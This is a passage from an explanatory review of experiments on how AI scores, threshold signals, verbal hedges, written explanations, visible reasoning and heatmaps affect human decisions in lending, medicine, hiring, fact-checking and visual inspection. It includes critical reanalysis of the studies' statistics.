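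Dreyfuss and Hoong treat 82% accuracy as the ideal. They write in their introduction that the 50% signal closed 40% of the gap between the exact-score result and that ideal, but by the accuracies they report, it closed about a third (4 of 12 points). The AI achieves 82% alone, so even with the best display, specialists did 8 points worse than if they had copied it. Lenders still have reasons to keep a person in charge, since they remain legally liable for their decisions and may have to defend a refusal against a discrimination claim.

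The advantage over the exact score is modest and somewhat fragile. Adjusting for which applications each person saw reduces it to 2.9 points, which is still statistically significant. About a third of the specialists came from Prolific and the freelance site Upwork. Among the rest, recruited through LinkedIn and the job site Indeed, the advantage is 4.0 points before the adjustment and 1.8 after it, and neither figure is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

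### How less information can produce better decisions

Someone who used the exact score perfectly would never do better with less detail. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it would reduce expected losses if a person used it optimally. In practice, people may misread information or give it the wrong weight, and the loan specialists gave the AI's score too little weight.

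Suppose a loan officer averages the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment with her own. If the AI's estimate is 55% and hers is 40%, she arrives at 47.5% and refuses the loan. If she learns only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, and that applicants in that range repay 75% of the time on average, she averages 75% with her own 40%, arrives at 57.5% and approves it.

The loan specialist's refusal was an error only because her impression added nothing to the AI's score. She based that impression on the same income and credit figures the AI had used, so averaging it with the score counted those figures twice. An applicant with a score of 55% is slightly more likely to repay than not, whatever the specialist's impression.

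The signal helps by grouping marginal scores with strong ones, but this grouping also prevents the officer from recognising a very strong score. The table shows the same officer in four cases, assuming that scores below 50% average 25%.

| Her impression | AI score | With exact score | With 50% signal | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 47.5%, refuses | 57.5%, approves | Approve |
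| 60% | 45% | 52.5%, approves | 42.5%, refuses | Refuse |
| 40% | 95% | 67.5%, approves | 57.5%, approves | Approve |
| 20% | 90% | 55%, approves | 47.5%, refuses | Approve |

The signal corrects her in the first two cases and makes no difference in the third. In the fourth, the exact score would have been strong enough to overcome her doubts, but the signal isn't. Whether the signal helps overall depends on how many cases of each kind she sees. The real specialists tended to follow the 50% signal when their own estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and their own view otherwise.

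If this explanation is right, the signal should help most when the AI's score is near the middle, where an exact figure looks like weak advice. The accuracy figures fit:

| AI score | No AI | Exact score | 50% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 81% | 87% | 91% |
| 34–66 | 61% | 58% | 66% |
| 67–100 | 70% | 75% | 78% |

Most of the improvement came from approving more good borrowers. With the exact score, specialists rejected 23% of the applicants who would have repaid, compared with 17% with the 50% signal. The share of defaulters they approved fell only from 44% to 41%.

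The other two thresholds, 70% and 30%, were just as simple but did not help. With the threshold at 70%, an applicant who scores 65% gets the same "No" as one who scores 20%, so a specialist who follows the signal refuses many people who would probably repay. Following a "Yes" at 30% means approving many who would probably default. A company that picks a round number for its traffic-light display without working out its break-even point could lose the benefit entirely.

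### When the officer knows more than the AI

The case for the simple signal weakens when the loan officer has information of her own. Suppose she phones an applicant's employer and learns that the applicant is about to lose their job, and that such news is four times as common among people who default as among people who repay. By Bayes' rule, she should divide the odds of repayment by four. An applicant with a score of 55% then has a 23% chance of repaying, and one with a score of 95% still has an 83% chance. With exact scores, she can refuse the first and approve the second. If she knows only that both scores are above 50%, and that scores in that range average 75%, she estimates a 43% chance for each applicant and refuses both.

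Some lenders arrange for officers to have such information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* describes a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers interview the borrower after the AI makes its recommendation. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate decisions when encouraged to question the AI, which suggests they had something to add.

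Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that officers will less often have information the AI lacks as AI systems gain access to more data. Their theory allows for such information, and under certain conditions the break-even score remains close to the best threshold. But that result only compares thresholds, so it doesn't guarantee that the best yes-or-no signal beats the exact score, which they regard as a question for experiments. In July 2025 they were still running tests in which participants had private information, such as an interview the AI had not seen.

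Dreyfuss and Hoong report another experiment, by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in which people on Prolific checked facts with an AI's help. Those who saw simplified scores did no better than those who saw exact ones. The task and the participants' experience differed from those in the loan study. The simplified display, which gave the average score within each range, was also based on a different theory. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

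A simple signal could also discourage officers from investigating. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which a person chooses among three actions, one of them a safe default, and investigating takes effort. A coarse yes-or-no signal from an AI makes this person better off once the saved effort is counted, but it lowers the value of their decisions by 17.6% compared with having no AI. An employer who bears the losses from bad decisions would therefore be worse off, even if staff liked the signal. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists had all the available facts on the screen, so the experiment could not show whether a simple signal would have led them to investigate less, for example by making fewer phone calls.

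### Differences by gender and experience

Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that the 50% signal raised accuracy over no AI by 9.5 points for men and 2.6 for women, after adjusting for the applications each person saw. The gain was 7.2 points for specialists with less experience than the median and 3.7 for those with more. The researchers suggest that men and less experienced staff are more willing to rely on AI advice.

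The unadjusted averages look rather different:

| Group | No AI | Exact score | 50% signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 69.7% | 68.8% | 74.8% |
| Men | 65.3% | 71.4% | 75.1% |
| Less experienced | 67.4% | 68.1% | 73.6% |
| More experienced | 68.5% | 72.1% | 76.8% |

Here men gain more than women compared with having no AI, partly because they start lower, and this difference is statistically significant in the adjusted analysis. Experienced specialists gain more than inexperienced ones (8.3 points against 6.2), but that difference is not statistically significant in the adjusted analysis.

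These data don't justify assigning the signal or the exact score by gender or seniority. All four gender and seniority groups were more accurate with the 50% signal than with the exact score, in both the adjusted estimates and the unadjusted averages. Men gained more than women from switching to the signal in the adjusted estimates (4.8 points against 1.4), but women gained more in the unadjusted averages (6.0 against 3.7).

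A person's own past decisions may be a better basis for choosing a threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong built a statistical model of how each specialist combined the AI's score with their own impression, and used it to predict which threshold would suit them. Under the model, 55% of specialists would stay on the 50% signal, 30% would move to the 70% signal and 15% to the 30% signal, with a predicted further gain of 2.5 points. The prediction is based on only ten decisions per person in each condition. *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2025) registers a trial of personalised thresholds with 200 to 300 loan specialists but gives no results.

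### Why people turn down information

At the end of the first experiment, the specialists chose what help to have for two more decisions. The exact score was chosen by 69 people, a yes-or-no signal by 45 and no AI by 35, so more than half preferred less than the full information. The researchers also asked how much of the 10-cent bonus people would give up for each kind of help, and carried out one of their answers. Those who chose the simple signal would give up an average of 3.8 cents per decision for it, compared with 2.4 cents for the exact score.

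These preferences only roughly matched what helped. Among specialists who had done best with one of the yes-or-no signals, half chose the exact score and 31% chose a signal. People who picked the exact score were even willing to pay slightly more for the simple signal (3.1 cents against 2.5). With so little money at stake, some may not have thought hard about their answers.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) found that people avoided information for a less innocent reason. According to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026), 2,512 online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They considered pairs of unemployed people who had each asked for $10,000. The AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%, and participants could follow its recommendation or approve both loans. The loans were real, but a participant's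 answers would decide them only if the researchers drew that participant at random, according to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025).

Altiorem's summary of the paper, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the borrower repaid. Participants could also choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% chose to see the risk prediction but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested in seeing the prediction than the others, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

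The explanation could reveal that the AI had counted an applicant's race or gender against them. People who saw this were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two applicants equally, which put the repayment bonus at risk. They could follow the AI without learning whether it discriminated by skipping the explanation. The difference between the two pay schemes faded when the explanation was presented as purely financial or when participants could not see the applicants' demographics, so the effort of reading the explanation can't be the main reason for the difference.

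Chan's participants could have seen the explanation for free, but some stood to gain by not looking. The loan specialists who chose a simpler signal had no such motive, because the applications they reviewed did not mention race or gender and they earned the same for a right approval as for a right refusal. They offered to give up a little pay for a display that made specialists faster and more accurate on average. A company that notices staff ignoring explanations can't tell from that alone whether they find the explanations tiresome to read or want to avoid what they show. Simplifying the display may help in the first case, but in the second it would make the evidence of discrimination easier to avoid.

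Chan also tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them use their own knowledge. In a second experiment, participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk. They stated what they would pay to find out whether the label was due to a two-year gap in employment. They then learned that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because they now had good reason to discount the label if it was due to the gap, but not if it was due to something else. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers walked them through the reasoning. A loan officer with private information faces the same problem, and neither an exact score nor a threshold signal can show her whether the AI has marked an applicant down for something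 she knows is harmless.

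## Language model answers with a confidence figure, a hedge or a written explanation

A *language model*, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers in ordinary sentences and can hedge an answer in words or give reasons for it. It can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Someone who reads a paragraph of medical or legal reasoning may be persuaded by how good it sounds, whereas a loan specialist who sees a score of 55% has only a number to weigh.

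### Hedges in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of verbal hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 US workers on Mechanical Turk eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source, including the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot search assistant in July 2023, half of them wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers put a hedge in front of half the answers, chosen at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

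| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", raised accuracy by 9 points over the same answers without hedges. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear", had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hedge, so the experiment doesn't show that first-person hedges work better.

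Random hedges could help because this AI was right only half the time, while people without it were right 74% of the time, so anything that made participants rely on it less was likely to improve their answers. In the first-person group, people were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%), so the hedges seem to have made them warier of the whole system rather than helped them pick out its errors. With a more accurate AI, the same wariness could lower people's accuracy. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which hedging reduced acceptance of the AI's answers without improving accuracy.

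The exact phrase matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer that opened with each of a range of phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, so each is probably based on only about 25 responses. Even so, there is a gap of 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", which mean nearly the same thing. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) adds that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean.

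### Longer answers and more confident readers

The hedges in Kim and colleagues' study were unrelated to accuracy, but a company could base hedges on the model's own probabilities. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and these probabilities match its accuracy reasonably well. Chatbots do not usually display them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can infer the model's confidence from its text alone. Their 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Most lacked the expertise to judge the exam questions themselves.

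People who read the standard explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A worker may therefore take an answer's length as a sign of its quality.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write each explanation in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. With the versions whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the model's accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured beliefs about the AI, so their results concern trust calibration rather than reliance. They also used models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

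### A written explanation or a probability

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, compared written explanations with probabilities on visual puzzles and on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each puzzle was a nine-panel grid with one panel missing, to be chosen from eight options. Participants earned 10 Israeli shekels (roughly $3) for each right answer, far more than in most of the online experiments on confidence scores.

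One hundred people, in five groups of 20, each did ten visual puzzles. The group without AI solved about 25% of them. The other four groups saw an AI's answer, which was right for six puzzles and wrong for four. One of these groups saw only the answer, and the other three also saw, respectively, a written explanation, a heatmap, and the probability the AI gave to each of the eight options. When the AI was wrong, people with the written explanation found the right answer in 16.2% of cases, compared with 37.5% for people with the probabilities.

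Cohen and colleagues first concluded that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors". They cited a test (p < .001) that compared six groups, although only five had taken part. The sixth appears to be the probability group's answers after the researchers applied a decision rule to them, which would mean that the test counted the same people twice. The paper also gave the same test statistic for error recovery and for accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake. The revised version compares only the four groups that saw the AI's answers, and reports that their recovery rates did not differ significantly (p = .055). It appears to be the paper cited earlier as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a title that no longer mentions a paradox.

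If the displays made no difference, gaps this large would still appear in about one experiment in 18, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. Each rate comes from 80 decisions by 20 people, with 13 recoveries for the written explanation and 30 for the probabilities.

The groups also worked on different puzzles, a problem that a bigger sample would not have solved. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and the probabilities from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles. The researchers picked ten puzzles for each group so that its AI got six right and four wrong. If the four that Claude got wrong were harder for people than the four that DCNet got wrong, the explanations would look worse than they were. The probabilities also showed the AI's second choice, which participants could consider if they doubted the first.

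Even if the difference in recovery is real, it had little effect on final accuracy. People shown probabilities corrected 17 more of the AI's errors than people shown explanations, but they also rejected 10 more of its right answers. They got 60.5% of answers right, compared with 57.0% for people shown explanations and 60% for the AI alone.

A smaller experiment in the same paper allows a cleaner comparison because it tested the same people on the same puzzles at each stage. Twenty-seven participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap.

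| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. When participants had disagreed with an AI that was wrong, the explanation did not lower their accuracy, which was 33.7% both before and after. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

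The decision rule that had inflated the first test took the AI's answer whenever its most probable option led the second by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the participant's. It would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right, well above either the participants or the AI alone. Because the rule used the probabilities to choose between the two answers, nobody had to interpret them. But the calculation covers only ten puzzles, and the researchers did not test the rule on a new group.

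#### Explanations that did help

The LSAT experiment had the opposite result. Eighty people answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six. This time the groups seem to have had the same questions.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
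| Explanation by LSAT experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanation accepted more right answers and caught more wrong ones. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, and their lead over each of the other groups was statistically significant.

Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast to the form of the task. LSAT questions are verbal, so a verbal explanation fits them, whereas readers have to translate a written account of a visual puzzle back into shapes. The way the explanations were produced may also have contributed. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on every answer option and showed participants the unedited text. Participants therefore seem to have read a comparison of all four options rather than a defence of one, and could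 check each comment against a short passage on the screen.

The probabilities were of little use here because the model often gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether it was right or wrong.

### How far an explanation moves medical students

The visual puzzles and LSAT questions contained everything needed to find the answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, used questions that depend on outside knowledge. They gave 15 cases each to 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years in Wuhan, China, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each case had five possible medicines, one of which was correct.

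Students first divided 100 percentage points among the five medicines. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right for 73% of cases, and divided the points again. The researchers paid students according to how much probability they placed on the right medicine, and also donated money for patients according to the students' accuracy. Half the students saw one recommendation, and half saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Some students in each half also saw a written explanation.

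| Probability on the right medicine | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

Explanations therefore produced a gain of 6.3 points when the AI was right and a loss of 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average effect was a gain of 3.3 points because the AI was usually right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues report a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 points in *AI Transparency Paradox*, another version of the same paper, so the direction of the two effects is more certain than their size.

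The effects were larger than average among students who initially disagreed with the AI, and explanations moved these students further towards its advice whether it was right or wrong. Those who had first favoured the right medicine and then received wrong advice placed 35.7% on the right one without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Those who had started out wrong and then received right advice placed 74.6% on the right medicine without an explanation and 88.4% with one.

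#### Inferring trust from a change of belief

Khanna and colleagues report that students treated explained advice as if the AI were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. They inferred these figures by calculating, for each decision, how accurate a perfectly rational person would have to think the AI was to change their mind as much as the student did.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. It assumes that when the AI is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong medicines. An AI with 73% accuracy then recommends medicine B in 73% of cases where B is right, and in 6.75% of cases where some other given medicine is right. The first figure is 10.8 times the second, so a recommendation of B should multiply the odds that B is right by 10.8. In general:

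- odds after the advice = odds before the advice × 4 × accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

A student who starts with 20% on each medicine has odds of 0.25 on B. The advice should raise them to 2.7, which is a probability of 73%. If she goes to 88% instead, she is treating the AI as 88% accurate. A student who starts at 30% should end at 82%. If she ends at 85%, her odds have risen by a factor of 13.2, and the formula gives an implied accuracy of 77%. (The paper uses this last example and gives about 85%, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

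| Implied accuracy of the AI | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

Students gave the AI more credit than its 73% warranted even without an explanation. When the AI was right, the explanation accounted for only about 4 of the 15 points by which students overrated it.

Under the formula, every large change of mind also counts as trust in the AI. A student who sees the recommended medicine and remembers why it is correct will raise her estimate sharply, and this counts as over-reliance. That probably helps explain why implied accuracy was higher when the AI was right. The figures are better evidence of the effect of explanations, which was measured by comparing randomly assigned groups, than of how much students overrated the AI.

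#### Probabilities with an explanation

Khanna and colleagues expected probabilities to protect students from misleading explanations. They conclude that the opposite happened:

| Probability on the right medicine | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explained | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Top two with probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

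When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' performance by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with probabilities. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the difference between these effects is about as large as its margin of uncertainty, so it could easily be chance. Explanations took away much of the protection that probabilities gave against wrong advice, but students who saw probabilities still did better than those who saw a single recommendation, with or without an explanation.

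That protection may have come partly from the second choice. The paper treats the two formats as giving the same information, but only one named an alternative medicine, which would sometimes have been correct.

The paper proposes showing explanations only when the AI is highly confident, or only to less skilled doctors. It estimates that these rules would be more valuable than always showing explanations, but it did not test them with students.

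### Visible reasoning and what only the person knows

Many chatbots now show some of the reasoning that leads to an answer. This differs from an explanation written afterwards to justify the answer, and it might expose weak steps. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people use information the AI lacks.

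Their 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates, answering alone before they saw the AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that decided who should be hired. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Participants earned 7.5 cents for each right decision and received no feedback.

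| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information | Agreement, extra rating | Accuracy gain from extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People sensibly followed the AI less once they had information it lacked, but the drop was smaller among those who saw its reasoning. They also gained less from the extra rating. Longer reasoning had no clear additional effect on agreement, unlike the longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. Chen and colleagues call agreement "trust", although it measures reliance.

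The gain in the last column is accuracy on the last 20 candidates minus accuracy on the first 20. According to the paper, reasoning modestly improved accuracy when both sides had the same information, so the smaller gain may partly come from a higher starting point. The agreement figures are more direct evidence that the reasoning drew people away from their own knowledge.

The researchers had also tidied the reasoning. The extensive version gave three arguments that all led to the AI's recommendation, and the brief version kept only the first. Reasoning that ended in doubt, or reached another conclusion along the way, might have had a different effect.

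### Explaining why the AI is unsure

If explanations persuade people because they give reasons for the AI's answer, explaining its uncertainty might work better. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 online participants, who checked eight factual claims with the help of a language model. For each claim, participants saw the AI's verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents they could open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or call for more research. One group also read an explanation of why the AI had reached its verdict, and another read which parts of the evidence had made it more or less certain. A third group instead read a sentence restating the verdict and percentage.

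| | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict (p = .164), on their confidence in their decisions or on their trust in the AI. But people who saw either kind of explanation reported basing about 60% of their decisions at least partly on it. The third group, which saw the verdict restated instead, reported basing 34% of its decisions at least partly on the restatement.

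The explanations of uncertainty may have been too hard to use. According to one, the words "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim, and this match lowered the AI's certainty that the claim was false. One participant found some of the AI's explanations "very contradictory and confused". The percentage was confusing too. One true-or-false verdict had a certainty of 31%, which can't be the chance that it was right, since the other verdict would then have been more likely. The researchers had calculated the figure from how evenly the model's probabilities were spread.

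Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with a little over half with either kind of explanation. People seem to have used the explanations as summaries, which saved effort without detectably increasing how often they accepted wrong verdicts. But the evidence was one click away, and the researchers had told participants that it was reasonably reliable. Few people open the source links in an ordinary chatbot answer, so they are more likely to read only the summary there.

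### When a written explanation helps

These results fit together if a written explanation helps mainly when the reader can check it with less effort or knowledge than it would take to solve the problem alone. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, give an example from a trivia tournament. A team of experienced players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and they answered nitrogen. One AI teammate answered carbon, with 93% confidence and an explanation that used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can find that mistake in seconds, and the team kept its answer.

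Across the tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The AI systems wrote their own explanations, however, so those that cited clues may also have differed in other ways. When people and AI disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher AI confidence was barely better than chance. Players sometimes trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the AI was right.

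The LSAT explanations were also easy to check, since the passage and all four options were on the screen. The medical explanations were easy to check only in part. In one case, the AI recommended a statin first and fenofibrate second for a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack, and noted that his cholesterol and triglyceride levels were above target. A student can quickly confirm those levels in the case notes. Deciding which drug should come first requires the knowledge that the question tests, and a student who lacks it can judge the argument by little except how convincing it sounds.

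No experiment here varied how hard it was to check the AI's answers while keeping the task the same, so this account rests on comparisons between studies with different people and different AIs. Checking is also not enough when the AI has left something out. The hiring managers could verify every rating the AI mentioned and still forget to count the one it had never seen.

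## Heatmap explanations for factory inspectors and radiologists

A heatmap, or *saliency map*, is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced an AI's prediction. It only shows people where to look, whereas a written explanation might persuade them by sounding good. Knowing where to look could make a prediction much quicker to check in jobs where people search a large image for something small, such as a faulty component or a lung lesion.

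In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested heatmaps on such work in two experiments with professionals. They preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and rules for excluding participants in advance.

### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

In 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, each judged photographs of 200 circuit boards. They had an average of almost 14 years' work experience. For each board, they saw an AI's quality score, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how accurate it was. About half the workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one.

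Suppose a board scores 60. A worker who sees only the score has to search the whole board for the reason. If she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the AI is wrong or she has overlooked something. A worker with the heatmap can go straight to the marked spot and compare it with a picture of a faultless board, which Senoner and colleagues gave to both groups. She can then reject the board if a component is missing there, or overrule the AI with good reason if the spot is only a speck of dust.

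The table shows the results of this experiment and of the second one, with radiologists.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
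| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesions caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Right predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of faultless boards a worker approves and the share of defective boards the worker rejects. Only 28 of the 200 boards were defective, so someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

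The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers took about five seconds per board with or without heatmaps. By the rates in the table, a typical worker made about 13 mistakes in 200 boards with the score alone and about 3 with the heatmap, while the AI alone would have made 5. Nearly all of this improvement came from cases where the AI was right. Workers without heatmaps overruled 6.5% of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 1.4% for workers with them.

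Workers with heatmaps also overruled more of the AI's wrong predictions, an effect few explanations had in earlier experiments. But the AI's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong about only five boards (two missed defects and three false alarms). Although the difference between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.007), it depends on how people reacted to photographs of those five boards, and another five might have given a different result.

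With heatmaps, 73% of the workers had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI alone. Everyone had the AI's score, so the experiment doesn't show how much the AI itself helped.

When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with members of the public on Mechanical Turk, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the factory workers. The researchers had expected heatmaps to help experts compare the AI's predictions with their own knowledge. The heatmaps may therefore have helped mainly by shortening the search, since people need little expertise to see that a component is missing once they know where to look.

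### How the test differed from the production line

The workers did the test at their own factory for their normal pay, on an interface modelled on the one Siemens uses for inspection. Senoner and colleagues call it a field experiment, but the workers judged prepared photographs, so a mistake would not have sent a faulty board to a customer. They also had at most 35 minutes for all 200 boards. Six of the 56 people who started ran out of time, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis, along with two who had approved every board. Including these eight did not change the conclusions.

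Defects were also more common than in normal production, at 14% of boards. Senoner and colleagues consider this a minor problem because both groups saw the same images, which makes the comparison fair, but the gain could still be larger or smaller on a real line. In the experiment, 26 of the AI's 29 warnings were right. If only one board in 200 were defective, and the AI caught defects and raised false alarms at the same rates, it would give about 220 warnings in 10,000 boards, of which only 46 would be right.

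Workers would see most heatmaps on faultless boards. A heatmap could be even more useful there, because they could dismiss each false alarm in seconds. Or they might get used to finding nothing and stop looking carefully. A 35-minute session can't show which would happen over months of work.

### Chest X-rays

In the second experiment, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays online in early 2024. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion. The AI's score worked as it did in the factory experiment, and the heatmap marked the areas most relevant to the AI's prediction.

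Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3), again without slowing them down. They caught the same share of lesions with and without heatmaps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Going by the reported figures, they wrongly saw a lesion in about 32% of the clear X-rays without heatmaps and about 23% with them. Senoner and colleagues say false alarms were common because missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

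Unlike the factory workers, radiologists with heatmaps followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong. The paper's discussion attributes the gains in both experiments to experts following more right predictions and overruling more wrong ones, but only the factory workers overruled more wrong ones. Radiologists overruled 57.7% of wrong predictions without heatmaps and 50.8% with them. This drop is uncertain because the AI was again wrong about only five images, and the paper reports no significance test for it. The drop also added few errors. Over 50 X-rays, a radiologist with heatmaps followed on average about four more right predictions, and only a third of a wrong prediction more, than one without.

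A smaller experiment found almost no benefit from heatmaps in a similar task. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and then to 88.5% with the heatmap, though the second gain could be due to chance. The heatmap may have influenced them less than it would have from the start, because they had already judged each scan with the AI's prediction.

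### When the highlight is in the wrong place

A heatmap can mark the wrong place even when the AI's prediction is right, because a separate method usually produces the heatmap after the prediction. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested the effects of such misplaced heatmaps in two simulated inspections of a chocolate factory, each with 30 people from a university's pool of volunteers.

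Participants saw a message that the AI had found the chocolate faulty or okay. They then had five seconds to inspect a mould of 81 chocolate bars and decide for themselves. In half the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI had reported one. There was no real AI. The researchers wrote the messages and placed the boxes themselves, so they could control exactly how often each kind of error occurred. In the second experiment, every fault was a small fracture that was hard to see:

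| AI's message | Box | Trials | Errors without boxes | Errors with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (right) | On the fault | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty (right) | Somewhere else | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Faulty (wrong) | On intact chocolate | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Okay (right) | None | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% |
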